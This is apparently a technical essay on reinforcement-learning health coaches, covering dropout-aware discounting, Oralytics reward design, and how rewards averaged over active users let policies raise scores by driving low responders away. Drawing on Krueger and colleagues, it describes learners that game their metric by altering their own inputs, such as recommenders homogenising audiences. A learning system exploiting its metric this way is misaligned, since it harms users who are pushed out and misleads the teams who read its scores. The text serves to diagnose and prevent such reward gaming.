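To check whether dropout is being counted twice, one can set the reward to 1 for every active week, keep the γ used in training, and compare a new user's estimated value with the average number of weeks that simulated users stay. With an 8% weekly hazard and no other reason to discount, both should be 12.5. Double counting would lower the estimated value to about 6.5.

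A discount factor below 1 can still be right in a simulator with exits. A health service may prefer benefits this year to benefits next year, and some learning algorithms are more stable with a shorter horizon. The modeller should write down the reason for the discount. If the reason is dropout, the modeller should use either the discount or the simulated exits, not both.

Fedus and colleagues train an agent with discounting in an environment where it can't die, then test it without discounting in one where it can.

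### When the hazard is uncertain

So far the coach has known each user's hazard. For a new user it usually has only a rough idea, and uncertainty changes the shape of the discount curve. Let λ be a user's constant but unknown rate of leaving, so that the chance of staying until time t is exp(−λt). Suppose the coach's belief about λ is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with parameters α and β:

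p(λ) = β^α · λ^(α − 1) · exp(−βλ) / Γ(α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability 1. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, average the survival curve over this belief:

S(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) · p(λ) dλ

S(t) = (β^α / Γ(α)) · ∫ λ^(α − 1) · exp(−(β + t)λ) dλ

The remaining integral has the same form as the gamma distribution, with β + t in place of β, so it equals Γ(α) / (β + t)^α. The result is

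S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α

By the same argument, the belief about the hazard of a user who is still active at time t is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β + t, so the expected hazard is α / (β + t). This is the continuous-time counterpart of the shifted-beta-geometric model that Fader and Hardie fitted to subscribers. The same mathematics describes both the variation in hazard across their customers and the coach's uncertainty about one user's hazard.

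Fedus and colleagues use the case α = 1 and β = 1/k, where k is the average rate. The survival curve is then 1 / (1 + kt), which economists call a *hyperbolic* discount curve. It falls quickly at first and slowly later. With an average rate of 0.08 a week:

| | Known rate of 0.08 | Unknown rate, average 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a reward 12 weeks ahead | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Weight on a reward 52 weeks ahead | 0.02 | 0.19 |
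| Expected rate after 52 weeks of use | 0.08 | 0.016 |

A coach that uses the average hazard therefore gives too little weight to the distant future. But Schultheis and colleagues prove that the slow decline makes the total value infinite when α is 1 or less and rewards stay above some positive amount, so a programme without an end date needs some other discounting as well.

#### How much the shape matters

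Fedus and colleagues tested the hyperbolic curve in a small environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. In each test episode, the environment draws a hidden hazard, which is the agent's risk of dying at each step. When the assumed distribution of hazards was correct, the hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried. When the curve's parameter k was wrong by a factor of two, the error rose to 0.493 or 0.814, depending on the direction of the mistake.

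This evidence for hyperbolic discounting is weaker than it looks. Using a discount factor of 0.975 also led to the best path, although the value estimates were inaccurate. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic error (0.235) was only slightly lower than the best exponential error (0.266). In Atari games, acting on hyperbolic values did not give significantly different results from acting on exponential ones. A coach with a few options may therefore lose little by using a single well-chosen discount factor.

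#### A policy that depends on how long the user has stayed

The larger practical change is that the best action now depends on time since enrolment. In discrete time, the discount for the coming week is S(t + 1) / S(t), the chance that someone who has stayed t weeks will stay another, so the state has to include t. Schultheis and colleagues call this ratio the hazard probability, but it is one minus the hazard. They criticise the method of Fedus and colleagues for producing a policy that never changes with time. A coach that applied the enrolment-day curve every week would treat a user who has stayed a year as if they had just enrolled.

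Suppose half of new users have a weekly hazard of 5%, half have 25%, and the coach can't tell them apart. Teaching the skill is then worth an average of 0.93 per new user, compared with 0.53 if every user had the average hazard of 15%, because the users with a 5% hazard would benefit for much longer. Among users who stay for one week, the average is 1.01.

With γ = 0.99, however, the best policy delays the lesson by seven or eight weeks, because each week of waiting screens out more of the users who are likely to leave. By then only about 40% of users remain, and roughly a third of the steady users have left without getting the lesson. This delay resembles the design fault in the liver programme from the first section. It is optimal in the simulator only because the lesson can't change anyone's dropout hazard and its benefits end when a user leaves.

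### When the coach's actions change the hazard

If the hazard depends on the action, no fixed discount factor can replace simulated exits. In the last section's example, a hard push yielded 1.5 units against 1 for usual coaching, but it was worth only 8.5 against 10 because more users left. Now remove the exits and use any fixed discount factor g. The two actions are worth

1 + gV and 1.5 + gV

where V is the value of the following week. The push wins by 0.5 whatever g is, because the discount treats both futures alike. A modeller could try every discount factor from 0 to 1 without finding one that makes the coach stop pushing.

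The discount has to vary with the action, as γ(1 − h(s, a)), because the chance of dropout, h(s, a), depends on the action. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes decision processes in which the discount depends on the state, the action and the next state. The standard results about optimal policies still hold if the discount always stays below some fixed number less than 1. A coach's discount never exceeds γ, so any γ below 1 meets this condition.

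*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) adds that the discount can be random and that only its average affects the values. A simulator can therefore either draw each exit at random or keep the user and multiply all later rewards by 1 − h(s, a), and the expected return is the same. The second method avoids the noise of random exits, but it requires the hazard itself, not only a record of who left.

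The same approach works when annoyance builds up, as long as the state includes a running measure of it, such as the disengagement risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) adds the total cost of past actions to the state, so the chance of continuing becomes an ordinary state-dependent discount.

Such discounts may be more than a device for modelling exits. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defends them on grounds of rational choice and allows values above 1. A survival probability can't exceed 1, so a coach needs only the part of that argument that covers values up to 1.

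### Benefits that outlast the app

The skill example assumed that a user who deletes the app stops planning walks. If the skill lasts, dropout should shrink only the rewards that depend on using the app, while γ still applies to all of them. A terminal value at exit achieves this. Here is the value of the same skill under different assumptions about what happens after a user leaves:

| After exit, the benefit | 8% hazard | 15% hazard |
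|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 1.02 | 0.53 |
| Fades by 20% a week | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| Fades by 5% a week | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Never fades | 9.90 | 9.90 |

If the benefit fades by less than about 16% a week, the coach should also teach users who are likely to leave. If a skill never fades, the coach has no reason to wait and see who stays, and a high dropout hazard is a reason to teach in the first week, before the user leaves. The triage rule therefore depends heavily on what people do after they leave, which usage logs don't record.

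### The cost term in Oralytics

All of this assumes a learner that plans ahead. Dropout and fatigue can affect a bandit's choices only if the modeller puts them into the reward. Oralytics, the tooth-brushing app from the first section, includes fatigue in its reward.

The app decides twice a day for 70 days whether to send a message. The health outcome Q is the number of seconds of brushing, minus any seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, gave the algorithm the reward Q − C instead of Q. The cost C is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a message, C is the sum of two parts:

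- ξ₁, if the user's recent brushing averages more than 111 seconds and the app has recently sent messages at more than about 50% of decisions
- ξ₂, if the app has recently sent messages at more than about 80% of decisions, however well the user brushes

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent decisions. The limit is lower for good brushers because the team believes they tire of messages sooner.

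The link to planning comes from the Bellman equation. A planner sends a message only if the expected immediate gain is greater than

η(s) = γ · (E[V(s′) | no message] − E[V(s′) | message])

which is the future value that the message destroys. An ordinary bandit sets η to zero. With the cost term, it sends a message only if the expected gain in brushing is greater than C, so C is a hand-made estimate of η. The team preferred this to a full planning algorithm because they expected too little data, and too much noise, to learn how messages change a user's later states.

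They tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ on simulated users built from 13 people's brushing records. Those people had received no messages, so the team had to assume how well messages work. Whenever recent messages exceeded the limits, the simulator multiplied the user's response to messages by 0.8, 0.5 or 0, and restored it a week later if the user was getting fewer messages by then. For each setting, they simulated 100 trials of 72 users and recorded the average and 25th percentile of total brushing quality.

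Setting both costs to zero was the worst choice for both measures at all three strengths of fatigue. The best costs were higher when fatigue was stronger. ξ₁ = 0 was best for the 25th percentile, because poor brushers rarely met the condition for that cost. The team planned to set both costs to 100. A good brusher who has had many messages would then get another only if the algorithm predicted that it would add more than 100 seconds, which will seldom happen.

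However, the test favoured the cost term, because the simulated users tired of messages under exactly the conditions that the term penalised. The test shows that a bandit benefits from a penalty aimed at the right conditions, but not that 50%, 80% and 111 seconds are the right limits for real people.

Every simulated user also stayed for all 70 days, although some of the 13 people had left their study early. A penalty for dropout would need to equal the increase in hazard multiplied by the value of keeping the user. If a message raises the chance of leaving by 0.1 percentage points and the user brushes for 100 seconds at each session, the penalty is about 14 seconds of brushing at the start of the 140 sessions, 7 halfway through and zero at the end. The Oralytics penalty doesn't depend on the time left. Adding a dropout penalty to an algorithm that already plans around simulated exits would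 again count dropout twice.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same formula for the reward in the real trial. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that 79 people enrolled, and they analyse the 72 whose data the system saved correctly. To check whether the algorithm had learned, they compared its estimates with those from simulated trials in which messages had no effect on the reward in the situation being tested. The algorithm had apparently learned to send evening messages to poor brushers who had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It also seemed to have learned not to send morning messages to good brushers who had received more messages and had opened the app the day before. In a third situation,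 the apparent learning was probably chance.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of the cost term, since every group had it. The tested situations had recent message rates of 20% and 45%, the first and third quartiles in the trial. If the trial kept the planned limits, the cost was zero in all of them. The cost may have kept the message rates low, or the algorithm may rarely have reached the limits even without it.

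## How a reward that counts only active users teaches a policy to drive people away

The penalties described so far lower a coach's score when it loses or tires its users. An active-user reward can raise the score instead, because the average across active users may rise when some of them leave.

Suppose 100 people enrol in a walking programme. Under coaching, 50 high responders each gain 1,000 steps a day and 50 low responders each gain 200. A gentle policy keeps everyone. A pushy policy sends more messages, which don't change anyone's gain but lead 40 of the low responders to delete the app.

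| | Gentle policy | Pushy policy |
|---|---|---|
| High responders still active | 50 | 50 |
| Low responders still active | 50 | 10 |
| Total gain of active users | 600 | 520 |
| Average per active user | 6 | 8.67 |
| Average per person enrolled | 6 | 5.2 |

The pushy policy scores 44% higher on the active-user average, although nobody walks further than before and 40 people have lost their coach. The last row assumes that people who leave return to their old habits. If they kept their gains permanently, both policies would score 6 in that row, and the improvement in the row above would still not reflect any increase in walking.

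The active-user average can also be higher under a policy that makes everyone worse off. If the extra messages cut each person's gain by a quarter, the pushy policy would still average 6.5 per active user and beat the gentle one, even though the gain per person enrolled would fall to 3.9.

### Which departures raise the average

If n active users have an average gain of m, and a user with a gain of x leaves, the new average is

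(nm − x) / (n − 1) = m + (m − x) / (n − 1)

The average therefore rises whenever the person who leaves was below it. In the example, the first low responder to leave raises it by (6 − 2) / 99, or 0.04. Each later exit raises it by more. Just before the fortieth low responder leaves, 61 users remain and the average is 8.56, so that departure adds 0.11. Real users all have slightly different gains, so even after the low responders have gone, some of the others are below the new average, and a policy that kept driving such users away would end up with only its best responder.

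The formula also penalises better retention. If a developer changed the pushy programme so that the 40 low responders stayed, the active-user average would fall from 8.67 to 6, and a team that watched only this figure would probably undo the change.

The covariance formula for simulated cohorts gives the same result for a whole policy. A policy can raise its active-user average by helping people walk more or by making low responders less likely to stay. For the pushy policy, the covariance between gain and staying is 1.6, and dividing it by the average probability of staying, 0.6, gives the extra 2.67.

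Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, names the two comparisons. The *common-distribution effect* compares two systems on the same inputs, and the *induced-distribution effect* compares each system on the inputs it brings about. If we treat users as the inputs, the pushy policy's common-distribution effect on gains is zero and its induced-distribution effect is 2.67. An ordinary randomised comparison of two versions of an app, averaged over the users who are still active, estimates the induced-distribution effect.

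Li's main example shows that such a comparison can mislead even when both systems lose the same number of users. Two chatbots each write a usable first email for 90 of 100 people, and the other ten leave. The first chatbot's emails are more often excellent, so 80 of its remaining users move on to a difficult request, compared with 10 for the second. The first chatbot succeeds on 72% of second requests and the other on 83%, although the first is at least as good at both kinds of request. A walking coach that led people to attempt harder goals could look worse for the same reason.

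### Where the incentive enters training

An active-user average can affect a policy in at least three places. One is a *pooled batch average*, where the learning algorithm receives a single reward each week, averaged over all active users. Suppose the programme lasts ten weeks and the pushy policy loses its 40 users at the end of week 1:

| | Gentle policy | Pushy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Active person-weeks | 1,000 | 640 |
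| Total reward | 6,000 | 5,280 |
| Average reward per person-week | 6 | 8.25 |

An algorithm that maximises a reward counting only active users will choose to push. If it plans ahead, it can learn that annoying low responders in week 1 raises the pooled reward in weeks 2 to 10, since those who quit are no longer counted. A bandit normally can't learn this because it ignores how its actions affect later weeks.

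A reward model fitted only to active days can also create this incentive. Suppose a developer uses logs from both policies to predict a user's gain in the week after a message, and drops everyone who has left by then. The average gain is 8.67 after pushy messages and 6 after gentle ones, so the model estimates that pushing adds 2.67, although pushing has no such effect. Any algorithm that chooses messages using these estimates, including a bandit, will push.

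Recording whether someone is a high or low responder would remove the false effect, since each type gains the same after either message. But the model would still omit the people who left. Pushing and not pushing would score the same, so even the smallest immediate advantage for pushing would lead the policy to push.

The problem can also enter at a third place, when a team chooses among finished policies. A team might train ten versions of a coach on a sound reward, then release the one with the highest average steps per active user. The versions will differ by chance in how many low responders they lose, and choosing by this average favours the ones that lose more.

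A *per-user return*, which sums each person's rewards from enrolment onwards, gives the coach no incentive to drive people away if rewards are positive and an exit is worth zero. A low responder who stays for ten weeks contributes 20, and one who leaves after the first week contributes 2, so the exit lowers the return by 18. The average return per person enrolled is 60 under the gentle policy and 52.8 under the pushy one. StepCountJITAI scores its coach this way. Both conditions matter, because an exit raises the return when rewards are negative, as the section on the exit state showed.

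### Neglecting dropout and exploiting it

A policy that maximizes per-user return can still serve low responders badly, as the best policy in the example of running and walking suggestions gave up on reluctant users. Here, losing a high responder after week 1 forfeits 90 in reward, five times as much as losing a low responder.

A policy *exploits* dropout if it drives people away because their leaving raises its score, and *neglects* dropout if it loses them as a side effect of something else because their leaving lowers its score little or not at all. Both can produce the same attrition curve, so usage data alone may not distinguish them.

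One way to test whether a policy exploits dropout or merely neglects it is to add an irritating message to the simulator that has no effect on users' steps and only makes them more likely to leave. A policy that exploits dropout will send this message, mostly to low responders, while one that neglects dropout should send it no more often than chance.

To stop exploitation, the developer has to remove the extra reward the policy gets when users leave, or keep the learning algorithm from discovering it. Preventing that discovery doesn't fix neglect, because the reward still has to favor keeping users who are easy to lose.

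### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning algorithms discover this kind of gain. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The main example is a news recommender that scores well when it correctly predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, including by driving away people who are hard to predict.

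In their terminology, an incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would take up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. With a pooled weekly average, the incentive to lose low responders is present but normally hidden from a bandit.

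Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same. The change tested most was *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. Every few steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This adds an outer loop of selection around the ordinary learning. Even if each learner optimises only its immediate score, the outer loop favours learners whose earlier actions have made their present task easier.

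#### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple test tasks in which a learner can either do what the designer intended or accept a worse score now for an easier task later. A policy that drives away a low responder makes the same trade if the annoying message slightly lowers this week's reward and the person's departure raises next week's average.

The first task is to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number. A learner fails the test if it accepts this extra error to make the other number easier to predict.

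The second task is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should care only about the present reward and defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is giving up present reward to improve its future inputs, which the designer meant it not to do.

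Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time without the outer loop, but often failed with population-based training and a large population. They failed more often when selection was more frequent and when there were more learners, since a larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner for the method to copy.

The learners sometimes failed even when selection happened after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggested that the outer loop also picks up a correlation between cooperating now and having a good reward, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too.

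Two control experiments support this account. With population-based training replaced by an outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps, learners cooperated only if the loop covered more than one step. With Q-learning, a discount factor of zero and no outer loop, 10 of 30 learners still came to cooperate most of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly observes rewards of 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting, so cooperation can seem at least as good. This happened only from a particular starting point, and otherwise the learner always came to defect.

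The correlation can mislead a coaching bandit. If an app has pushed one group of users for weeks and treated another gently, the pushed group will have lost its low responders. In the pooled data, rewards will be higher for pushing than for gentle treatment, so the bandit may learn to favor pushing.

#### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*. Several learners train in parallel on separate copies of the task and swap copies at every step. If a learner makes its task easier, the next learner on that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours learners that do this.

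In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. An exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped all the Q-learners from settling on cooperation.

#### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks something. Users of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. Seeing it also makes them more interested in similar articles. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks, and the outer loop selects among 20 of them by accuracy.

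Accuracy is averaged only over people who still use the service, so it works like a reward that counts only active users. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the audience faster and changed users' interests faster and by a larger total amount. The simulated audience typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders could change their users more simply because they learn faster, so the researchers also compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above about 60%, but less when it was lower. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders benefited from the incentive.

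In this experiment, context swapping had no significant effect on how far the audience changed under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. The researchers think this is because the 20 audiences' tastes diverge, so swapping moves a recommender from an audience it suits to one with different tastes. The same problem would arise for a coach if several policies took turns with groups of users that had already changed in different ways.

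This experiment is the nearest experimental evidence for the main worry about active-user rewards, but its model is very crude. The model is built so that the audience changes even without the outer loop, so the experiment shows only that selection can make the change faster or larger. The results also held only when user types were about equally common at the start and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

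A health coach that uses a bandit can still learn to drive people away. A team adds an outer optimization loop by hand when it tunes the bandit's settings to raise an average over active users, or releases the best-scoring version every month.

### Groups that leave because a model serves them badly

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of hiding the incentive, which is that a learner may still do something incidentally when it has no incentive to do it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that uses their term, adds that the shift can grow when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data it has already altered. Earlier work on fairness had shown that repeated retraining can drive out a whole group even if no learner exploits the group's departure.

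Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, start from speech recognisers, which make more errors with minority accents. Training minimises the average error, to which a small group contributes little. If people with those accents give up on the product, they supply less data for the next version, which may then serve them even worse. The paper describes the size of group k as

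Nₖ(t + 1) = Nₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss (a measure of how badly the model serves it), ν is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of new arrivals.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to coaching. Suppose a coach sets the same goal difficulty for everyone. On the difficulty scale, half of the users do best at +1 and half at −1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the goal and that user's ideal, and the share who stay is exp(−loss). After each round, the developer resets the goal to the average of the current users' ideals, which minimises their average loss.

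With equal groups, the goal is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stay. Equal numbers of new users then join, so the balance could in principle last forever. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the goal moves towards it, more of its members stay, and the goal moves further. Near the balanced point, an imbalance grows by about 10% a round, doubling roughly every seven rounds. Eventually the goal sits near one group's ideal, and fewer than 2% of the other group stay each round.

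In this example, each new goal is the best one for the people using the app at the time, and nobody is trying to drive anyone away. A learner that looks only one round ahead is enough to produce the loop. It ignores dropout each round, and eventually one group has nearly gone.

#### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimization*, which minimises the loss under the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current mix. In practice, the training ignores losses below a threshold η and squares the excess above it:

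minimise the average of max(0, loss − η)²

This method gives the most weight to the users whom the model serves worst. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but the developer has to assume a minimum size for the smallest group. The paper proves that if the worst loss stays low enough, no group's share of users falls below that minimum. The paper acknowledges that this condition is hard to check in practice.

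In a simulated classification task with two equal-sized groups, ordinary training served both well at first, but after about 300 rounds one group's accuracy had collapsed in most runs. The robust method kept accuracy at about 80%.

In another test of the method, a thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with the help of an autocomplete system, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. Some tweets came from a collection of African-American English and others from Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

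This is better evidence than a purely artificial example, but the researchers simulated the repeated rounds from survey answers and did not observe anyone leaving over time. They also assigned dialects to the workers by giving them tweets to copy, and workers who said they would continue might not have done so.

Applying the method to a walking coach would require a carefully chosen loss. If a low gain counts as a high loss, training will concentrate on people who gain 2 whatever the coach does, and will give extra weight to anyone who had flu or whose tracker broke. Hashimoto and colleagues recognise the general problem that noisy records can look like a badly served minority. A loss that measures avoidable annoyance, or the shortfall from what a user could have gained, would be more sensible but harder to estimate.

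#### Equalising what makes people leave

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), Zhang, Tekin and colleagues asked whether common fairness rules would stop the feedback loop. They used the same equation for group size and assumed that larger groups get decisions that suit them better. They proved that if a service starts with almost no users, once a group's share begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking.

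Three familiar rules did not prevent this. One gave both groups the same cut-off, another the same rate of positive decisions, and the third the same rate of false positives, but none of these quantities determined who stayed. In simulations, one group could come to dominate even when the other had more new arrivals.

In the long run, the ratio of the two groups' sizes approaches

(βₐ / β_b) · (1 − π_b) / (1 − πₐ)

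where β is the number of new arrivals per period and π is the share of existing users who stay. If equal numbers join a coaching app each week, but 95% of group a and 80% of group b stay from one week to the next, group a will be four times as large. An average over active users then counts group a four times as heavily, although both groups enrolled at the same rate.

When people leave because of the model's errors, requiring equal average losses across groups keeps the groups in the same ratio as their arrivals. If people leave for another reason, the developer has to equalise that factor across groups instead. Zhang and colleagues give a method for finding a suitable rule from a known model of how people join and leave, but they acknowledge that developers often lack such a model. Their experiments used artificial data and a census dataset with no record of users leaving, so they had to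 add the departures themselves.

Equal outcomes can also be a bad target for a coach. If low responders can gain no more than 2, the coach can equalise gains only by limiting high responders to 2 as well. Equalising the burden of messages would make more sense if that burden drives people away. That again depends on knowing why users leave, which is seldom clear from usage logs.

### What a deployed coach can show

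*pH-RL* (el Hassouni, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest case from a deployed coach, a small trial in which a system chose messages for users of MoodBuster, an app with an online course for low mood. The 27 participants were research staff, students and friends, and the researchers did not select them for depression. The system sent messages at random three times a day for one week, then used a learned policy for two weeks. The reward combined the share of messages each person read with the number of mood ratings they entered.

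Six participants barely used the app, and another eight became inactive during the second and third weeks. The direction of the result depends on whether the average includes inactive users:

| Average reward | Week 1 | Week 3, inactive users included | Week 3, inactive users excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Evening | 1.20 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

El Hassouni and colleagues concluded from the rewards that the system increased adherence. But the averages rise only when the later figures exclude inactive users, which would raise them even if the learned policy had no effect. The trial also had no comparison group that continued to receive random messages, so although the policy may have helped, the results can't establish that.

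The trial illustrates how easily an average over active users can make a decline look like an improvement. It is not an example of a coach that drove people away. The researchers kept inactive users' data in the training set, and they report that interaction with the app did not cause the inactivity. Some participants stopped because they were told to, and others because they thought they had tested the app enough.

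There seems to be no well-documented case of a deployed health coach that learned to drive away its low responders. The evidence that one could comes from theory and simulation, and the best experiments concern news and text prediction. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a team that reported results for active users alone would probably record such a policy as a success.

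## Counting everyone enrolled, and what to record for those who left

Drug trials face a similar problem, because patients who do badly on a drug often stop taking it. The usual remedy is *intention-to-treat analysis*, which compares everyone assigned to one treatment with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they kept to it. A modeller can likewise score a coaching policy by averaging over everyone enrolled, so that driving someone away no longer removes them from the average. But the modeller then has to choose a value to record for the weeks after someone leaves, and with some choices the departure still doesn't lower the policy's score, or even raises it.

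### Dividing by the weeks due

The enrolled-user reward is

total reward / total user-weeks due

A user's weeks due are the weeks since they enrolled, up to the length of the programme, whether or not they are still active. For example, three users of a twelve-week walking programme might each gain 5 units in every active week and nothing afterwards. One has finished all twelve weeks, one enrolled twelve weeks ago but left after two, and one enrolled three weeks ago and is still active. Their total gain is 85 units. Dividing by the 17 active weeks gives 5 units per week, and dividing by the 27 weeks due gives 3.1. Dividing by 36, as if all three had enrolled twelve weeks ago, gives 2.4, which is wrong because it counts nine future weeks as weeks with no gain.

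Oralytics, the tooth-brushing app, has an objective of this kind. Trella and colleagues define it as the expected value of

(1 / NT) · Σᵢ Σₜ Rᵢₜ

where N is the number of participants, T is the 140 decision times that each of them has, and Rᵢₜ is the reward from participant i at decision time t. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* writes the same goal as a total, without dividing by NT. The two versions rank policies identically, because the coach can't change N or T.

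### How Oralytics scored missing brushing

In the Oralytics data, the average brushing score depends heavily on which sessions are counted. In the 72 usable records, the score was zero at 47.7% of decision times. The other sessions averaged 131 seconds, more than the two minutes dentists recommend, but the average over all sessions due was about 69 seconds.

Trella and colleagues score a missed session as zero, and the trial's outcome measures have no separate category for missing sessions. A zero can therefore have several causes. The toothbrush uploads its data only when the user docks it properly, so a session that never reached the server could look like a missed one. Someone who went back to an ordinary toothbrush would also score zero, despite still brushing. Someone who quit in week 3 would have the same record from then on as someone who stayed in the trial but never brushed.

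The system handled its own software failures differently. If data were malformed or unavailable, it stored the decision point but left it out when updating the policy. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened twice, for one participant each time. In one case, a server had started ignoring data requests because there were too many of them as more people joined.

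A full denominator can also hide dropout when researchers build a simulator from the data. Trella and colleagues set how often each simulated participant opens the app by dividing the number of days the real person opened it by 70. Someone who opened it every day for five weeks and never again would become a simulated user who has the correct average but never drops out, opening the app on a random half of the days for all ten weeks.

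### Who can be left out of the denominator

An analyst can safely exclude people only for reasons that the coach cannot influence. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, for example, the team removed some participants who turned out to be fraudulent. These people should never have enrolled, so they don't belong in the denominator. (The algorithm's list of participants wasn't updated to match, however, so for up to a day it assigned some people treatments meant for others.) The seven Oralytics participants whose data the system saved incorrectly are a similar case, since the cause was an engineering fault.

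Other exclusions are less clear. In MiWaves, when a participant travelled to another time zone and missed a self-monitoring period, the software skipped that decision point and the algorithm left it out of its updates. Missing a self-monitoring period is a sign of low engagement, so these points would probably have had low scores. They made up less than 3% of the total, too few to matter much, but the same rule could seriously distort results in a programme where a third of users had stopped responding.

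A programme can also lose people from its denominator by accident. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, decides whether to send a notification each time a participant's phone detects that they have arrived at a grocery store or restaurant. The reward is 1 if they open the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise, so it is always observed (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*). If information about the situation, such as the weather, is missing, the team codes it as "Unknown" and keeps the decision in the data.

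But if someone deletes the app or turns off location tracking, the phone presumably stops reporting arrivals, and that person adds no more zeros. An average per arrival would then cover only active users, even though no reward is missing. One remedy is to use each person's earlier weeks to estimate how many arrivals they would have had. The team expected two to four a week.

### What to record for the forty who left

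Eysenbach describes intention-to-treat analysis as assuming a negative or neutral outcome for everyone who drops out, and calls it "the only chance to avoid this bias". That claim is too strong, because the assumed outcome can itself introduce bias. Suppose everyone in the MoodGYM trial had improved by 4 points. If the analyst recorded zero improvement for the 25.3% of the MoodGYM group and 10.7% of the control group lost to follow-up, the average improvements would be 3.0 and 3.6 points, and MoodGYM would appear to do harm.

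The choice matters just as much for a coach's reward. In the last section's example, 50 users gain 10 and 50 gain 2, in hundreds of steps a day. The gentle policy keeps everyone and scores 6. The pushy policy loses 40 of the low responders, and its score depends on what the modeller records for them:

| Value recorded for the 40 leavers | Average for the pushy policy |
|---|---|
| None, and they leave the denominator | 8.67 |
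| Last gain carried forward (2) | 6.0 |
| Half the last gain (1) | 5.6 |
| Zero | 5.2 |

The last three rows all divide by 100, but the coach's incentive to keep people differs between them. If leavers keep a share k of their gain, the pushy policy scores 5.2 + 0.8k, which is 0.8(1 − k) below the gentle one. Suppose the extra messages also raise the gain of the 50 high responders. With zeros recorded for leavers, the high responders' gain must rise by more than 1.6, or 16%, for the pushy policy to score higher. With half the last gain recorded, a rise of more than 8% is enough. If the modeller carries the last gain forward, any rise is enough, because losing the other 40 no longer lowers the score.

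Carrying the last value forward can even reward a policy for making people quit. Suppose the pushy policy sets low responders an exhausting one-week challenge, which raises their gain from 2 to 5 before 40 of them quit. The modeller records a gain of 5 for each leaver in every remaining week, and the policy's average gain in those weeks is 7.2. An algorithm that plans ahead could learn to push people to a brief peak even if they then quit.

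Recording zeros for people who left changes the estimated effect of pushing in the last section's reward model from 2.67 to −0.8, so the model no longer predicts a benefit from pushing.

The same choice affects measures meant to protect the worst-served users, such as the 25th percentile in the Oralytics simulations. In the walking example, the pushy policy raises the 25th percentile among active users from 2 to 10, because low responders are only 10 of the remaining 60. Among everyone enrolled, with zeros recorded for leavers, the 25th percentile falls from 2 to 0.

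### Measuring or imputing the missing outcomes

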